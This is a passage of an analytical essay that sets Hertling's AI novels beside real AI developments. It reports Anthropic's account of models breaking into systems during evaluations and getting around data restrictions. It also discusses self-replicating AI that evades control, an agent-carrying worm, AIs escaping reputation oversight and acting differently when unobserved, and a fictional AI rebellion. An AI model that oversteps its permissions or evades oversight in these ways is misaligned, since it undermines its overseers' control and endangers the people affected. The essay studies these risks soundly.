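The resemblance does not extend to self-protection. Anthropic judged that the models in the four cases had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. The tasks also gave them little reason to protect themselves, since a model doesn't need to keep running after the test to retrieve a piece of data.

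Milder cases occurred in other evaluations and in Anthropic's own daily use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists incidents including models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effect.

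Anthropic found the break-ins much as Keyes does, by going through records. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### Accident and design

The large laboratories set out to build powerful general-purpose AI, which doesn't fit Hertling's central idea that AI would arrive by accident. Development also went in the opposite order from the novel, where a tool for one office task grows into a general intelligence. Real language models acquired general ability first, from training on huge amounts of text, and writing email became one of their many uses.

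The result was still partly accidental. A model that learns to predict text also picks up skills that nobody programmed one by one. Hackenburg and colleagues beat the debaters using general-purpose models, which they told to persuade by giving information. Developers created the models deliberately but couldn't list in advance everything the models would be able to do.

This also answers the friend who told Hertling over lunch that programmers weren't clever enough. Hertling got around that objection by having the AI emerge by accident. The laboratories instead wrote a program that learns, and the learning produced abilities that no programmer could have written by hand. Hertling had part of this answer, because ELOPe learns from old email, but he used the learning only to explain its skill with language.

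No known AI system has taken over a company, but Ryan's part in the story has become much easier. He needs a night of skilled programming to give ELOPe its directive, whereas anyone can now give an agent a goal in a sentence. Today's agents can also plan, the ability that Hertling's technology list left unexplained. A present-day Ryan would still need access to everyone else's mail, and a company that controls its systems properly wouldn't let one programmer grant that alone.

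## The imagined worlds of 2025, 2035 and 2043

ELOPe begins as a company's product, and its makers can try to switch it off. In *A.I. Apocalypse*, the AIs come from a virus that its author can't control. The Russian mafia forces Leon Tsarev to write the virus. He knows little about computer viruses but hopes to study biology, so he draws on biology instead. His virus, the Phage, changes as it spreads, and it copies useful algorithms from the machines it infects, much as bacteria take up genes from one another. The variants that spread fastest and defend themselves best displace the rest.

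Leon's uncle, a criminal programmer, loads the Phage onto 5,000 computers while Leon sleeps. According to the review at Fourmilab, telephones, door locks, vehicles and utilities have stopped working by the time Leon wakes up, and New York is starting to burn because the fire trucks can't move.

The Phage keeps evolving. Copies that work together accomplish more than copies that work alone, so a software equivalent of multicellular life appears and then becomes intelligent. Feld describes tribes with trading patterns, a society and a will to live. They also judge one another by reputation. The human characters consider options ranging from shutting the new AIs off to negotiating with them. According to the Potomac Institute's review of the series, *Looking at the Edge of the Singularity*, the humans eventually decide to encourage AI but to communicate with it better.

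### Life on a different substrate

Hertling calls the evolution of general intelligence from simple viruses the biggest leap in the book. In his 2013 post on the novel's technology, he pointed to a paper on simulating the evolution of viruses on the model of DNA, and to Frankenstein, a virus that two researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas designed to assemble itself from other programs' code. This research supports the way the Phage spreads and takes code from other programs, but not the way it becomes intelligent.

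Hertling matched the stages of the awakening as closely as he could to the history of life, from single cells to multicellular organisms and from evolved to learned intelligence. Because of this parallel, he considered the event inevitable, though probably not at the novel's speed.

The analogy shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that it must. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more copies, and bacteria have thrived for billions of years without becoming intelligent. A computer virus targeted by security software might only get better at evading detection.

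His concession about speed is also larger than it sounds. Life took more than three billion years to reach human intelligence, so evolution would have to run about a trillion times faster to do the same in a day. The Phage has a head start because it begins with working code and can copy more, but in 2012 there was no intelligent program for it to copy.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory worm that carries an open-weight model and uses it to adapt its attacks to each machine. This worm makes a fast-moving, intelligent virus more plausible than it was when Hertling wrote, but its intelligence comes from a model that people trained.

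The same is true of the other AI systems that existed by 2025. Developers chose the training data, set the objective and adjusted the model's parameters to meet it. Today's AI didn't come from programs that evolve by copying themselves, though the idea is old. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces such programs back to Darwin, a program from Bell Labs in 1961.

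The word "evolving" can be misleading. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that repeatedly modifies its own components, for example by training itself on data it has generated. An agent can do this without the process that drives the Phage, which is competition with rivals to leave more copies.

### Breeding AI and letting it run wild

Some biologists now make an argument close to Hertling's. In a 2026 *PNAS* paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment does the selecting. The AI industry resembles the breeder scenario more than the ecosystem scenario in which Hertling's Phage evolves.

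In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Steels uses the same word as Hertling, calling it "inevitable" that AI development will tap into the power of evolution, probably soon. But he and his colleagues start from AI that people have already built. Such systems could pass on what they had learned and redesign themselves deliberately, without waiting for lucky mutations, which largely removes Hertling's problem with speed. They also wouldn't need to be very intelligent to do harm, since even the rabies virus manipulates the animals it infects.

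The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that today's AI is thoroughly domesticated. Evolved creatures are driven to preserve themselves because their ancestors' survival depended on it. A language model gains nothing by deceiving someone, because the deception doesn't help it make more copies of itself. Boudry accepts that selection in the wild could eventually produce AIs with drives of their own, but only after millions of rounds of reproduction.

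Müller and his colleagues think domestication is a poor guide. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape. This is a good reason to doubt that breeding will keep AI tame, but it doesn't show that AI would have a motive to escape. Their other argument doesn't depend on motive: if control over copying is imperfect, the systems that happen to evade it will leave the most descendants, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. However, this selection can't begin until some AI is copying itself.

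Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry* that Boudry agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat and disputes only how near it is. He also supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, which points to a weakness in the novel. The Phage runs on electricity that people supply, so a strain that shuts down the utilities risks destroying itself.

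In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable signs that a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. The strongest evidence for Hertling's forecast would be AIs that spread between computers unaided, pass on changes that affect which copies survive, and become more intelligent over many generations. A worm carrying a trained model meets only the first condition. If self-copying agents became common but none grew more capable, that would be evidence against it.

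### A society of agents

Language-model agents have already formed something that looks like the Phage's society. Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), its members spent two days on tribal bonding and two building institutions before settling into a stable society. Governance, religion and mutual aid all appeared within days. The site also has a reputation system, based on "karma" scores.

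Hertling's pace looks less absurd beside that timetable, but the agents had an advantage because their underlying models had learned from huge amounts of human writing, including much about tribes, religions and online forums. They could therefore reproduce the forms of a society without needing one. *Agents in the Wild* calls this gap between social output and social substance an "illusion of sociality". The Phage's descendants have not learned from human writing, and they develop trade because it is useful to them.

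The site's size is also deceptive. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage listing more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, or about four comments per agent and one post for every two agents. The standard for social behavior in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) is back-and-forth conversation and repeated interaction, which a large membership doesn't guarantee.

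It is also unclear how much of the activity the agents initiate themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) says there are no human users in the loop, but *Agents in the Wild* points out that people can post through their assistants. Karma also has little influence on the members because most of their work is elsewhere, and an agent that everyone on Moltbook dislikes can still manage somebody's calendar.

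### The everyday technology of 2025

Hertling also defended the ordinary technology in *A.I. Apocalypse*, most of which he could trace to something that existed in 2013. Early in the novel, Leon runs across a street, trusting the compulsory "SafetyPilots" to stop the cars. Hertling reasoned that collision avoidance would arrive before fully self-driving cars because partial automation is cheaper. He thought concern for safety and lower insurance risk could make it mandatory within ten years, or by 2023. This is the only item in his list with a deadline, and his "could" presents it as plausible rather than as a firm forecast.

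Leon and his friends escape the burning city on a package-delivery drone. Hertling argued that an aircraft without a pilot can fly slowly to save fuel, which would make such deliveries economical. The book's drone is solar-powered and has to land before dark, though he admitted that a real one would probably carry batteries. His argument covers the cost of flying but not whether regulators would allow it.

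Phones in the novel also serve as full computers. Their owners knock them against one of the cheap screens found nearly everywhere, and the display moves to the larger screen. Hertling's precedents were the Ubuntu Edge, a design for a phone that doubled as a computer, and Bump, an app that exchanged data between phones when users knocked them together.

Hertling told the reader who had noted the absence of Google Glass that it hadn't been invented when he wrote the manuscript. He also doubted that such a small screen would suit anything more than summaries, but said that full-screen glasses might come later. If they do, they will weaken his prediction about public displays, because people who wear a large screen won't need them.

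Hertling justified the humanoid robots, which the virus AIs take over, by arguing that stairs, doors and utensils are made for human bodies. Honda's ASIMO and Boston Dynamics' ATLAS already existed, so the novel's main assumption is that such robots would be common enough for a virus to find them in a city.

The communications network is the least likely item. Avogadro has given away so many routers that it has become the only supplier, and a master password in all of them can shut down the internet. Hertling conceded that no such password existed and that commercial mesh networks, in which devices pass data along to one another, had mostly ended up in old hotels. He argued only that a single supplier could build in a back door. He put the plot ahead of plausibility here because the humans needed a weapon against the Phage, and a monopoly on routers gives them one.

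### Government by reputation

By 2035, in *The Last Firewall*, Leon and Mike Williams run the Institute for Applied Ethics, which licenses every AI. The strongest AIs, called Class IV, are a thousand times more intelligent than a human. Half of all people are unemployed, but a guaranteed income has abolished poverty. Voters accept the AIs because of this prosperity, though an anti-AI party is protesting in the streets.

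The Institute in the novels relies on reputation. The Potomac Institute describes scores for how trustworthy and valuable to society each individual is, and according to the fourth book's Goodreads description, only AIs with a good record may increase in power. An AI that wants more computing power to prove theorems, for example, has to earn it by treating others well, and loses the chance if it cheats them. ELOPe steals servers because they help with its goal, whereas under the Institute's system the same desire for resources gives an AI a reason to behave well. The Institute doesn't have to know what each AI ultimately wants.

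Feld contrasts this system with the three laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbid robots to harm people, require them to obey, and let them protect themselves only within those limits. Whoever writes a fixed law has to anticipate every kind of harm, whereas under a reputation system even conduct that nobody foresaw can be punished. But the punishment comes only afterwards, so the system offers little protection against an AI that needs to misbehave only once.

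The rating system also works only if others can see what an AI does and can withhold something it needs. Adam, the novel's villain, escapes both conditions by cutting itself off from the global network, as Fourmilab explains. Nobody can rate conduct they don't know about, and an AI with its own resources can ignore a bad rating. The warning signs are a series of murders and the silence of the team that the Institute sends to investigate. This kind of failure follows from the evolutionary argument, since imperfect control favors whichever AI evades it.

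Even without an AI like Adam, the ratings would be hard to trust. Humans can't easily judge the work of something a thousand times more intelligent, so other AIs would do much of the rating, and they might trade favorable scores. An AI with a ruined reputation might also start again under a new name. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify each AI, which is still far off. On Moltbook, for example, agents register with a software key and don't have to name a human operator.

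Reputation systems for machines also have supporters outside fiction. In a 2025 opinion piece for Fortune, the head of the robotics company OpenMind proposed adapting the verification and reputation systems that people use for one another. A company that sells robot technology has an interest in making robots seem trustworthy, but the idea is testable. Researchers could make agents' access to computing depend on their ratings, then compare how the agents behave when they believe they are being watched and when they don't. Good behavior when they believe they are unobserved would support the approach of Hertling's Institute, while collusion or worse behavior in private would count against it. Mass unemployment with a guaranteed income would be easy to recognize in 2035, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI is a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

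### Limits and rebellion

The backlash against Adam sets up *The Turing Exception*. In Walker's account at Fourmilab, the United States bans all but weak and obedient AI, and China joins the ban. The ban is a disaster because about 80% of the world economy depends on AI. Millions of people who had uploaded their minds to computers are left in suspension. Catherine Matthews smuggles copies of stranded AIs and uploaded humans to an island in Canada, where AI is still legal.

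After Miami is destroyed, governments limit AIs everywhere to Class II, a fraction of their former intelligence. XOR, the underground group of AIs, runs simulations to compare its members' chances of survival if they attack or wait, and eventually attacking looks safer. An AI in the African desert uses solar power to start converting the Earth into material for computing.

The limits make an attack by XOR less likely to succeed, but they also make waiting look more dangerous. Suppose XOR estimates, before the limits, that its members have a 30% chance of surviving if they attack and a 50% chance if they wait. If the limits reduce those chances to 20% and 10%, attacking becomes the better choice even though the AIs are weaker. With other numbers, waiting would remain the better choice. The plot is therefore a warning about how governments impose limits on AI, but it isn't evidence that limits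 generally make war more likely.

Walker partly sympathizes with the AIs. In his Fourmilab review of the third book, he calls the permanent subordination of intelligent beings slavery, and he wonders how people would answer an AI that asked, "By what right?" Whether the charge applies to real AI depends on whether it has interests of its own.

In the 2043 rebellion, XOR's members want to survive and resent what they have lost. Boudry sees no such drives in current systems. Researchers could test for them now by telling AI agents that new restrictions are coming, giving them an opportunity to interfere, and seeing whether they take it even when their assigned task gives them no reason to.
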